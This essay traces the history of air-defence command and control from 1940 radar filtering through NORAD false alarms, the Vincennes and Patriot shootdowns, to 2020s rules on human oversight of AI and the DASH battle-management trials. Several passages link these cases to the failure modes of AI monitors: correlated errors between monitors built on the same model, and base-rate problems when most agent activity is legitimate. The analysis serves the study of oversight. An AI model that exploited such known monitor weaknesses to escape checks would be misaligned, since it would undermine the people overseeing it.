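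The Germans still inflicted severe losses. "Fewer than half" may even be a better rate than the 31 per cent of British sorties that engaged when ordered to intercept in 1940, although the first figure describes a single action and the second covers 54 days. Heligoland shows that nearly an hour of warning could be wasted because nobody had set up a way to pass it to the people who needed it, but it does not prove that fighters needed a control system to win.

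At Pearl Harbor, the radar operators could report what they detected, but the officer who received their report did not have enough information to interpret it. On 7 December 1941, operators at the Opana radar station in Hawaii detected the approaching Japanese aircraft about an hour before the attack. They telephoned the office that was supposed to pass on such reports. The officer there, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, knew that a flight of American B-17 bombers was due that day but not where it was. He concluded that the radar had detected the B-17s, and he did not pass on the warning.

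Tyler was in effect doing a filter room's work alone, with no plots from neighbouring stations to compare and no liaison officer to give him the bombers' position. He took an unknown formation for the expected B-17s and treated it as friendly, the opposite of the mistake at Barking Creek, where staff could not account for a group of British aircraft and treated them as hostile. He needed a way to check his explanation, such as an up-to-date position for the B-17s. A rule to treat every unexplained track as hostile would not have helped, because he thought he had explained this one.

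The RAF had itself fought without a working radar chain in France in May 1940. According to Wing Commander Pat Hancock, who flew in that campaign, the Germans quickly destroyed the mobile radar network near the French frontier, and the squadrons went back to flying patrols. The armies around them were also collapsing, so it is impossible to say how much the loss of radar contributed to the defeat.

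### Explanations for the success

*An Information System Won the War* (Holwell and Checkland, 1998) gives one of several explanations for the system's success. It treats the system as an information system built without computers, in which the action people need to take determines what they need to know. A Sector controller had to put fighters in the right place, so he received tracks for his own area and the positions of his own squadrons, rather than every plot on the coast. The explanation also fits Heligoland, where the fighters based no decisions on the radar operators' information.

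*The Air Defence of Great Britain, 1920–1940* (Kirby and Capey, 1997) examines the same history from the perspective of operational research. The Biggin Hill trials and the experimental filter room at Bawdsey let people test procedures before they had to rely on them. But research could improve the system only if commanders acted on it. Researchers had warned about the filter room in January, yet the dispute over it lasted well into the battle.

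Jon Lindsay's *Strategic and Organizational Conditions for Success* also considers the nature of the task, which both explanations can easily miss. Lindsay argues that Britain won because it had a well-managed solution to a well-constrained problem. Germany had the harder problem of forcing a country to give in through air attack, and its organisation was more insular. One constraint on the British problem was the Messerschmitt 109's limited fuel capacity. German bombers needed the fighter's protection by day, and its short range largely confined escorted raids to the area south of the Thames.

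If Lindsay is right, a similar system should succeed elsewhere under certain conditions. Four follow from his argument, and each failed somewhere in 1940.

| Condition | Where it held | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The threat has few ways to attack | Escorted daylight raids on the south-east | Night raids, which did not need escorts |
| Warning lasts longer than the response takes | Deep raids on London in September | Fast, high fighter-bomber raids in October |
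| Every node uses the same picture and procedures | One map grid and one set of track numbers | Radio frequencies that differed between Groups |
| Someone can settle disagreements and change the procedures | Park's instructions within No. 11 Group | The Big Wing dispute between Groups |

These failures are better evidence of why the system worked than the victory is. The same commanders, radar stations and telephone lines did well against large daylight formations and badly against night raiders, so good organisation can't have been enough on its own. The Big Wing dispute shows that a familiar problem wasn't enough either, since it concerned daylight fighting and the weakness was in the organisation. But this evidence comes from one air force in one year, and nobody can tell from it how far a condition can weaken before the system stops working.

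Several other explanations compete with these. Aircraft supply and fighting over home ground explain how Fighter Command could withstand weeks of fighter losses. According to *Backs to the Wall*, Fighter Command's reserve of Hurricanes and Spitfires ready for immediate issue fell from 292 on 10 August to 127 on 7 September, although the factories built 454 in about the same period. In the 54 days of the research branch's study, enemy action destroyed or damaged 1,206 British fighters but killed, wounded or left missing only 569 aircrew, because many pilots baled out unhurt over their own country. Even so, Fighter Command was about 200 pilots short in early September.

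The loss figures also limit how much can be credited to the control system. Each side lost roughly one fighter for every fighter it destroyed, and the RAF analysts counted the German bombers shot down as a bonus. Ground control brought British pilots to the battle but gave them no clear advantage over the German fighters once they arrived.

German decisions greatly affected British losses. In the first week of September, Fighter Command had one aircraft destroyed or damaged for every 5.2 sorties that engaged. In the week from 15 September, it had one for every 9.9. The control system had not changed comparably between those weeks, but the Germans had switched their main attack from the airfields to London, at the limit of the Messerschmitts' range, and had restricted many of their fighters to close escort.

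Historians disagree about how much that switch mattered. Dowding wrote that the damage to the airfields and their communications was serious, and that the Germans luckily did not realise it. The German historian Horst Boog argues in a paper printed by Probert and Cox that another two weeks of such attacks would not have broken the defence, because Fighter Command could have moved its squadrons out of the Messerschmitts' range or brought in others from quieter Groups. Boog is plausibly right that the force would have survived, but fighters based further inland would have had less time to stop bombers over Kent and the coast.

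Some of these German errors were the kind that a filter room exists to prevent. The head of Luftwaffe intelligence, Josef "Beppo" Schmid, left British radar out of his main assessment in July. He later estimated Fighter Command's remaining strength by subtracting the Luftwaffe's exaggerated claims of fighters destroyed from his original figure, and he greatly underestimated how many fighters British factories were building. By early September, Luftwaffe intelligence believed that only 150 to 300 British fighters were left. Fighter Command had 558 Hurricanes and Spitfires ready for combat on 1 September.

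The German signals intelligence service had more realistic figures, but Göring and the commander of the main air fleet facing London preferred Schmid's. Sebastian Cox blamed the structure of the Nazi state, in which information travelled upwards and rival departments kept what they knew to themselves. This supports Lindsay's contrast between the two organisations. Britain's success therefore depended partly on its opponent misreading the battle, and no one copying the Dowding system can count on that.

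## Faster threats and more automation, 1940–2003

The RAF could not effectively counter the night raids that began in earnest in September 1940, because its pilots could rarely see the bombers. Over the next sixty years, air defenders repeatedly met threats that were too fast, too low or too hard to see for their existing chain. They responded by removing nodes or automating them, which changed the decisions left to the remaining people.

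### Night fighters and a map-like screen

Dowding's successor at Fighter Command, Douglas (1948), wrote in *Air Operations by Fighter Command from 25th November 1940 to 31st December* that the defences had claimed 79 night bombers in September and October, about half of one per cent of the sorties the Germans were thought to have flown. On 14 November nearly 500 aircraft bombed Coventry for more than nine hours. The RAF flew 123 fighter sorties that night without a conclusive combat.

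Some twin-engined fighters already carried their own radar. Its range could not exceed the aircraft's height, because echoes from the ground drowned out anything further away, and it was never more than about three and a half miles. The controller therefore had to bring the fighter within three miles of the bomber, at roughly the same height. But the tracks on a Sector's table were about four minutes old, and a bomber flying at 240 miles an hour covers 16 miles in that time. The controller could estimate where the bomber was now, but if he misjudged its course by ten degrees, his estimate would be almost three miles out.

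The solution was ground-controlled interception (GCI), which came into use early in 1941. A GCI station had a radar aerial that turned through a full circle, so it could follow aircraft over land. Its display worked like a map, with the station at the centre and each aircraft shown as a bright spot at its distance and direction from the station. The controller watched the bomber and the fighter on the same screen and spoke to the fighter's crew by radio. Once the fighter was close enough, its radar operator guided the pilot until he could see the target.

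GCI shortened the chain but still relied on a person to guide the fighter. One station did work that had previously needed a coastal radar station, the filter room, plotters and a Sector controller, with no telephone relay between the radar echo and the order. The fighter and its target also appeared on the same display, with almost equally recent positions. The main weakness was that the early sets could not measure height accurately.

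The disadvantage was low capacity. If each interception took a controller ten minutes, he could attempt 57 against nearly 500 bombers during a raid as long as the one on Coventry, and many attempts would fail. By day, a single order could send a whole squadron against a large formation.

Claims rose quickly in 1941. In March the defences claimed 43 night bombers. Fighters made 22 of those claims, and fighters using their own radar made half of the 22. On the night of 10 May the British claimed 28 bombers from more than 500 German sorties, or about 5 per cent. That was ten times the rate of the previous autumn, but it is weak evidence that GCI was effective. Single-engined fighters, whose pilots searched by moonlight, made 19 of the 28 claims. The twin-engined fighters defending Britain made four, which is less than 1 per cent of the German sorties. All these claims may also be inflated, since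 the daylight claims of 1940 were far too high.

The results over several months are more persuasive. From March onwards the radar-equipped fighters had the steadiest record, because they could fight in weather that made single-engined fighters useless. By the summer most of the German bombers had left for the war against Russia, so GCI did not face a second winter of raids on the scale of the first. When about 50 aircraft attacked Merseyside on 1 November, the defences claimed six, or 12 per cent, although this figure includes claims by the guns, which had better radar by then.

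Douglas thought that success depended first on the skill of the ground controller and then on that of the fighter's radar operator. He considered their skill more important than the faults in their equipment, and he was short of people for both jobs. He also thought that radio countermeasures did as much as any other defence until March. They interfered with the beams that German crews used for navigation, which sent bombers to the wrong place without the defenders having to find them.

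For fighters without radar, Douglas and General Sir Frederick Pile, who commanded the guns and searchlights, removed the controller from the final approach. In the autumn of 1941 they divided the searchlight area into boxes 44 miles long and 14 miles wide. A fighter circled a fixed vertical beam in the middle of its box. When a bomber entered, the outlying searchlights swung towards it, so the pilot could see where to go without waiting for an order. The scheme took time to work properly, but it remained in use for the rest of the war.

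### The flying bombs of 1944

On 13 June 1944 Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft that carried almost a ton of explosive. It usually flew at 350 to 400 miles an hour, at 2,000 to 3,000 feet, and could cover the 70 miles from the Kent coast to London in about 12 minutes. Fighters had little speed advantage over it. A fighter that was 30 miles an hour faster than the bomb and started 2 miles behind it needed four minutes to catch up, during which the bomb flew another 23 miles.

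Gunners had to aim ahead of the bomb, which flew about a mile in the ten seconds a shell might take to reach it. In 1940 gun crews had tracked the target by hand, used a mechanical predictor to estimate its future position, and set a fuze to burst the shell after a fixed time. A fuze error of a tenth of a second moved the burst by roughly 200 feet.

By the summer of 1944 machines could do nearly all of this. Once an operator had selected a target, the American SCR-584 radar tracked it automatically. An electrical predictor used the radar's measurements to calculate where the shell and the bomb would meet, and aimed the guns. Each shell carried a proximity fuze, a tiny radio that detonated the shell when it detected a strong enough reflection from something nearby. The crews still selected targets and loaded the guns.

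Commanders still decided where to put the guns and where fighters could fly. At first the guns stood on the North Downs, south-east of London, with fighters patrolling in front of them. Pilots chasing a bomb could follow it into the gunners' fire, so the gunners sometimes had to stop firing. A bomb they hit could still fall on a village. On 13 July Air Marshal Roderic Hill, who commanded the home fighters, decided with Pile's support to move the guns to the coast without waiting for the Air Ministry's approval. The heavy guns were firing from there about four days later.

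The new belt reached about 10,000 yards out to sea and 5,000 yards inland, and a bomb flying at 350 miles an hour crossed it in about a minute and a half. That left gunners too little time to ask a filter room to identify each target. They largely did not need to, because Hill had banned fighters from flying low over the belt, so almost anything low and fast there was a flying bomb.

By the usual figures, the guns shot down 17 per cent of the bombs that entered the belt in the first week, 60 per cent by 23 August and 74 per cent in the last week of the month. On 28 August, 97 bombs approached and only four reached London. The guns stayed on the coast throughout these weeks, so the improvement must have come mainly from the new equipment, more guns and practice. These three changes came together, so nobody can now separate their effects. The move probably helped from the start by letting the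 gunners fire freely.

The flying bomb also suited automation unusually well because it flew straight at a steady height and speed, as a predictor's calculations assumed a target would. A bomber that began a 30-degree banked turn as the gun fired would be about 300 yards from the predicted point ten seconds later. No gun or fighter could stop the V-2 rockets that followed in September. They arrived faster than sound about five minutes after launch, and the defenders could only attack the launching areas and supply lines.

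### SAGE and the computer's tracks

Nuclear weapons made it much more dangerous to let a bomber through. Losses of 5 or 10 per cent on each raid could wear down a conventional bomber force, but a single nuclear bomber could destroy a city. Bombers were also faster. A jet flying at 600 miles an hour covers 80 miles in eight minutes, compared with the 20 minutes that Fighter Command had in 1940.

The US Air Force responded with SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), which began operating in 1958 and used computers that filled whole buildings. The work had five steps.

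1. Radar stations sent their reports to the computer over telephone lines, without anyone reading them aloud.
2. The computer compared each report with the predicted positions of known tracks and updated the track that fitted.
3. If the computer lost a track or confused two, an operator pointed a light gun at the echo on the screen and corrected it by hand.
4. Staff compared the tracks with flight plans and investigated any that matched none.
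5. An officer chose a target and a weapon. The computer calculated the interception and sent instructions to the airbase.

Later versions sent the course directly to the fighter's autopilot, which steered for part of the flight. The pilot still took off, operated the fighter's radar and landed. The computer had taken over most of the filter room's work and nearly all of the Sector controller's calculation of interception courses. Officers still identified doubtful tracks and assigned weapons, so a human remained in the loop when the system committed a fighter or missile.

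SAGE never faced an attack, so exercises are the only evidence of how well it worked. The results of a 1960 exercise, kept secret until 1997, reportedly showed that the defenders would have intercepted no more than a quarter of the attacking force. Low-flying bombers reportedly often escaped detection, and faster calculation could not help against aircraft that the radars had missed.

Britain took longer to automate. The RAF's first post-war network, ROTOR, was still entirely manual. A powerful new radar then let individual stations detect raids and control interceptions themselves, and the RAF abandoned the larger network. Faster bombers gave air forces a reason to automate, and the Linesman project of the 1960s was meant to bring in computers like those of SAGE. It ran years late and had too little computing power.

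### The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

By the 1970s the main threat to the United States was the ballistic missile. A missile fired from the Soviet Union would arrive in about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine in perhaps ten. The country had no defence against a large attack. Officials urgently needed to know whether a warning was real, because the president might respond to it by launching American missiles before Soviet warheads could destroy them.

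On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the Pentagon and the headquarters of the bomber force showed a mass Soviet attack because a simulation had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though the president was not aboard. Duty officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, found that none had detected any missiles, and ended the alert after about six minutes.

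A different fault caused the alarm of 3 June 1980. The number of missiles shown on the screens kept changing and differed between headquarters. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected nothing. The alarm recurred three days later, and engineers traced it to a failed 46-cent chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to other headquarters. This equipment constantly sent messages reporting zero missiles to test the lines, and the chip had changed some of the zeros to twos.

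In both years the officers were able to correct the machines' errors because the errors had entered after the sensors, whose own data was still sound. At Canewdon in 1939, the fault was in the radar station itself, and the staff had no equally good source to check it against. In 1979 three headquarters displayed the same attack, but their agreement was not independent confirmation because all three were showing the output of one computer. Two AI monitors built on the same model may similarly agree because they share the same error.

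Practice probably made officers better at checking warnings. Senators Barry Goldwater and Gary Hart reported in 1980 that NORAD had recorded 147 false alarms in 18 months that were serious enough for officers to evaluate as a possible attack. Such frequent alarms may also make a real warning easier to dismiss, but there was never a real attack to show whether they did. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate computer centre and added error checks to its messages.

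### The *Vincennes* and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system connected a powerful radar to computers and missiles. Aegis could track many aircraft at once but could not identify their type, so the crew had to make that judgement. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the event from the ship's recordings.

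The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots was sending loose equipment across the operations room. Captain Will Rogers concentrated on the gunboats and relied on an air-defence officer sitting beside him for reports on aircraft.

| Time (GMT) | Distance in nautical miles | What the recordings show | What the crew believed or did |
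|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | Airliner climbing after take-off | Treated it as unidentified and assumed hostile |
| 06:50 | About 40 | Airliner sending only a civilian code | Announced an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | Airliner climbing | Rogers planned to fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 | Passing 10,000 feet, still climbing | Rogers held his fire |
| 06:53 | 15 to 16 | Airliner climbing | Reports of a descent began; Rogers decided to fire |
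| 06:54 | 8, at impact | 13,500 feet | Two missiles hit the airliner |

The F-14 label came from a misread IFF signal. An operator selected the airliner's track as it left the airfield and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The track moved towards the ship, but the IFF set kept receiving signals from the range of the airfield, because someone had to adjust that range by hand. A code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s appeared briefly on the set. Investigators thought it could have come from a military aircraft on the ground, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

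The reports of a descent are harder to explain. They came mainly from a petty officer whose own console showed the airliner climbing. He may have read out its distance as if it were its height. Medical officers who advised the inquiry suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already expects. Three others in the room supported his report, but they may not have reached that conclusion independently. The air-defence officer passed the report to Rogers without looking at his own console, which would have shown the aircraft climbing.

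Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers really had less than one minute to decide. But lack of time cannot explain everything. At least 20 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision, which was enough time to glance at a console, since that takes a second or two.

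Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching from a military airfield and had not answered warnings. He also argued that without the F-14 label the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and the crew would probably have acted the same way. If so, the initial assumption that the aircraft was hostile did more harm than the petty officer's mistake.

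But Crowe was reviewing his own side's actions, and he had already given the public the crew's version. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* contrasts his early statement that the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor with the inquiry's finding that it was climbing inside it. David Carlson, the captain of a nearby American frigate, later wrote that he had tracked the same aircraft and judged it harmless. He had more time to think because it was not flying towards his ship, but his judgement suggests that the data allowed a different conclusion.

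The unanswered warnings were also weaker evidence than they seemed. It was unclear which aircraft the calls were meant for, and the airliner's pilot, busy with the climb and two air traffic control centres, was probably not listening to the distress frequency.

Aegis had tracked the airliner correctly, so the main errors were human, but the design made them easier to make. The large screens that Rogers used could show a track's course and speed but not its altitude. US Department of Defense investigators recommended adding altitude to those screens and making the IFF set follow the selected track. They also wanted clearer radio warnings and exercises in which airliners flew among the attackers. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

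### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft in 2003

The crew of the *Vincennes* had to identify the aircraft themselves, but the Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, uses software to classify targets. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, explained in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the steps of engaging a ballistic missile are too complex and fast for a person to take part in each one. But he had warned in 1992 against relying on automatic mode.

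During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the Pentagon, judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably so. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado, which was descending towards its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The software's criteria covered the many types of such missile in use worldwide, and the Tornado's descent matched them. The aircraft did not answer the battery's IFF signal, probably because its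 transponder had lost power, which could happen without any cockpit warning.

Other checks had failed before the Tornado appeared. The battery lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Some of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the soldiers could not see the wider air picture. The US Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that they acted within their orders when they launched the missile, in what US Central Command called "perceived self-defense". The RAF inquiry found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed them.

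To give themselves another chance to check targets before firing, commanders then kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. On 2 April radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. By Hawley's account, an officer at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. In automatic mode, that allowed the first available launcher to fire. The Patriot missile found no ballistic missile when it searched for its target. It hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

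Postol, a critic of the Patriot, suggested in MIT Technology Review that batteries close together had picked up one another's radar signals. That would explain the false tracks but not why a launcher fired, and accounts of the firing conflict. According to the official summary described in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the summary did not specify how. Hawley thought the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He gives more detail, but he was also defending a warning he had made eleven years earlier.

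The evidence on training mostly supports him. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, quoted an Army board that criticised "rote drills" and thought the system too lethal for crews with such limited training. MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users. Tests before the war had shown that the software could misclassify aircraft, but the operators' training did not cover this. The RAF inquiry also found that crews had learned to recognise general types of threat but not to spot false alarms.

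Because friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, even a small error rate was dangerous. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so two wrong shots amounted to one for every 20,500 sorties. But there were only nine real missiles to engage, so two of the 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, hit friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at defended areas, two wrong shots would have been about 0.2 per cent of engagements. Software and training designed for a heavy missile attack were poorly suited to airspace filled mostly with friendly aircraft. A monitor watching AI agents that do mostly legitimate work has a similar problem.

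The Defense Science Board recommended repairing the IFF system, sharing the air picture between units and giving operators more control. The Army changed its training and added more oversight of decisions to fire. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its approval, even in self-defence. Hawley pointed out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission. He was also sceptical of relying more on supervisors, because people are poor at staying alert through uneventful hours and then intervening correctly within a minute.

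### A pattern drawn from famous failures

The false alarms and the shootings all involved mistakes by people as well as weaknesses in machines, but in different proportions.

| Case | Machine error | Human error | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979 | Simulation displayed as a real attack | Testing arrangements that let it reach the live system | Sensor data, which officers used |
| NORAD, 1980 | Failed chip altered the missile count | Message design without an adequate error check | Sensor data, which officers used |
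| *Vincennes*, 1988 | None in tracking; important data hard to see | False report of a descent, passed on unchecked | Height on the console, which the officer did not read |
| Tornado, 2003 | Aircraft classified as a missile; transponder failed | Criteria too broad; codes missing; label accepted | A change in flight path, which the crew did not wait for |
| F/A-18, 2003 | False missile track | Launchers made ready in automatic mode | An order to abort, which nobody gave |

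As threats became faster, people stopped measuring positions, then plotting them, and then aiming, but they kept the authority to fire longest. A Patriot operator with a minute to accept or reject the system's label for a target could contribute much less than a filterer comparing plots, and was exposed to the automation bias that later experiments measured. People corrected the machine when they had a separate source of information and enough time to consult it. NORAD's officers had both, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little time and little independent information.

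The *Vincennes* case does not fit any simple version of this pattern. The machine had the correct height, which was available to the crew, but they still overrode it with a false report. GCI gave one controller a better picture and more direct influence over the fight, so faster or harder threats do not always reduce the human role. The flying-bomb defence was extensively automated and worked well, largely because the target was predictable and Hill had cleared friendly fighters out of its way.

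These cases also differ in much more than their degree of automation. Nobody can know whether the two aircraft would have survived in 2003 if the Patriots had been in semi-automatic mode, or how many ballistic missiles would have got through. Hawley's 1992 warning is stronger evidence than an explanation devised after the event, but he was judging only one system.

The most serious problem with these cases is that they became well known because something went wrong. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, likewise takes its case studies from shoot-downs of airliners and friendly aircraft. Routine corrections leave fewer records. The US Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts at least 60 false alarms of missile attack around Kuwait in the 1991 Gulf War, many of which ended within minutes. If operators face 1,000 false tracks and fire on two of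 them, investigators will write reports only on those two failures.

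## Rules and experiments on people supervising AI, 2020–2026

Lawmakers and defence ministries wrote rules on human oversight before there was much experimental evidence on how many errors people catch and miss when supervising modern AI.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The most detailed civilian rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, published in July 2024. It covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people for loans. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to:

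- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A separate article requires the organisation using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

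The word "separately" makes a large difference. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent. If the second reviewer trusts the first, the pair will still miss 20 per cent.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers have certain abilities, but it does not specify what share of errors they should catch or how many minutes they need. A stop button may satisfy the wording and still be useless against an agent that deletes a database in one second. Awareness of automation bias is also hard to verify, since a person can know about the bias and still have it.

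These duties were not yet in force in December 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amending regulation postponed them by 16 months for stand-alone high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The amendment did not change the substance of the oversight duty. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes more cosmetic than real, because they delayed the duties without fixing that problem.

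### Military rules in the United States and Britain

The AI Act does not apply to military systems. The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 version requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

That wording does not require a person to approve every shot. Commanders can also exercise judgement by deciding where and when to switch a weapon on and what it may attack, much as Roderic Hill did in 1944 when he banned fighters from flying low over the gun belt. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and before use. The directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend ships and bases from these reviews, because an attack may be too fast or too large for a person to approve each shot.

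Britain's policy of June 2022 calls for "context appropriate human involvement in weapons which identify, select and attack targets". Asked in Parliament how the government would turn this into guidance for officers, Baroness Goldie replied for the Ministry of Defence that officials and military colleagues were still exploring how to put the policy into practice (Parallel Parliament, *Autonomous Weapons*, 2022).

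There is a reasonable argument for a flexible rule. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, an overview of ministry-sponsored research, points out that the reasons for involving people differ between systems and uses. A person who sets the limits of a minefield-clearing robot needs different information from one who approves an air strike. But an officer cannot tell from the phrase alone whether a particular arrangement is acceptable. Keith Park's 1940 instructions were also flexible, but they were far more specific.

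The British position is harder to assess because of how the government has defined an autonomous system. Enemark notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that the definition requires a system to understand "higher-level intent" and choose a course of action without human oversight. Few if any existing weapons would qualify, so the ministry's assurance that it operates no lethal autonomous weapons may rule out very little. A broader definition, similar to one the International Committee of the Red Cross adopted in 2021, would include some weapons already in use.

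The policy may also be changing. According to Gadget Review's *UK Military Looks At Allowing Lethal Strikes With Zero Human Intervention*, the armed forces minister, Al Carns, suggested that exceptional circumstances might require removing people from targeting decisions. The ministry had begun reviewing its rules on autonomous systems in February.

In *Britain's military AI revolution*, published in October by the research charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) argued that secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards put human control at risk. In November, Overton (2026) added in *Autonomous military targeting* that the Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm. Without those records, the ministry cannot know how often its checks miss an error.

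In *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, written for the think tank Chatham House in September, Tinline (2026) is more concerned about dependence on the United States. Tinline argues that Britain can develop advanced military technology without giving up its autonomy or its American alliance. The "kill switch" in this debate differs from the stop button in Article 14 because a foreign supplier or government could use it to switch off a system even if British officers had full authority over it.

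Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, share this concern and want mandatory testing. They also describe an American strike on a school in Iran, in which an AI system reportedly chose the target from out-of-date information and the people checking it did not notice. If the checkers used the same information, they had little chance of noticing the error, and their approval was no more independent than the agreement among three American headquarters that showed the same false missile attack in 1979.

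These questions will become more pressing if Britain completes its Digital Targeting Web, a planned network that resembles the Dowding system in purpose. *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the network as connecting sensors, decision-makers and weapons across all the armed services. General Sir Richard Barrons, who helped write the 2025 defence review, told MPs that the network is now "the architecture of command and control", according to Drone Wars' *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*.

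### The DASH trials

The closest modern test of the 1940 controller's job is DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of American experiments. In each two-week trial, software developers build AI tools that suggest actions to battle managers, the military staff who direct aircraft and other forces in combat.

The first trial took place near Las Vegas in April 2025. MilitarySpot, a military news site, reports that four companies and an Air Force software team worked with American and Canadian air battle managers in a simulated battle. In the second trial that summer, six companies and the Air Force team built tools to match weapons and aircraft to targets. The developers first watched crews work without AI, and then crews with AI competed against crews without it.

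In the third trial, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel faced harder problems. They had to plan whole courses of action, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting warship, taking account of risk, fuel, timing and supporting forces.

| | Second trial | Third trial |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken by AI | About 8 seconds | Under 1 minute |
| Time taken by people | About 16 minutes | About 19 minutes |
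| Number of options | AI 10, people 3 | No comparison published |
| Valid options from AI | About the same rate as people overall; 70 per cent in one case | 97 per cent for the best tool |
| Valid options from people | No figure published | 48 per cent |

Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force gave the times and numbers for the second trial in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* gives the accuracy figures and reports that AI generated 30 times as many options as people. Claude's figures, ten options against three, give a ratio of only about three to one, so the two accounts must be based on different counts. Henley gives the official results of the third trial in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

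Claude was enthusiastic about the speed but warned that some of the AI's options would not work. One type of error was proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor for a target under cloud, which could stop the sensor from detecting it. He expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future.

Checking the AI's options uses up much of the time it saves. If a battle manager spends one minute on each of the ten options, the whole process takes just over ten minutes instead of 16. The crew then decides only 1.6 times faster, even though the AI produces options 120 times faster. The battle manager could save time by stopping at the first valid option. With 70 per cent of options valid, that would take about a minute and a half on average, provided the battle manager could reliably recognise a valid one.

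Large numbers of options make the problem worse. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. A person who looked at each solution for ten seconds would need 50 minutes per problem. A person or a program must therefore filter the options before they reach the battle manager, as the filter room did with radar plots, and the battle manager will not see whatever the filter removes.

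The third trial's result, 97 per cent against 48, compares the best AI tool with the typical performance of people in difficult conditions. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the participants under pressure. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and weapons data beforehand, which the computer retained but people tended to forget.

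The company behind the best tool had also helped it by reorganising all the data and translating the written instructions into a form its software could use. Producing a course of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning, and Ohlund considered none of the tools ready for operational use.

The simulation also could not fully include weather, so in the third trial staff introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. The high score therefore does not show that the developers had solved the second trial's problem with infrared weapons and cloud.

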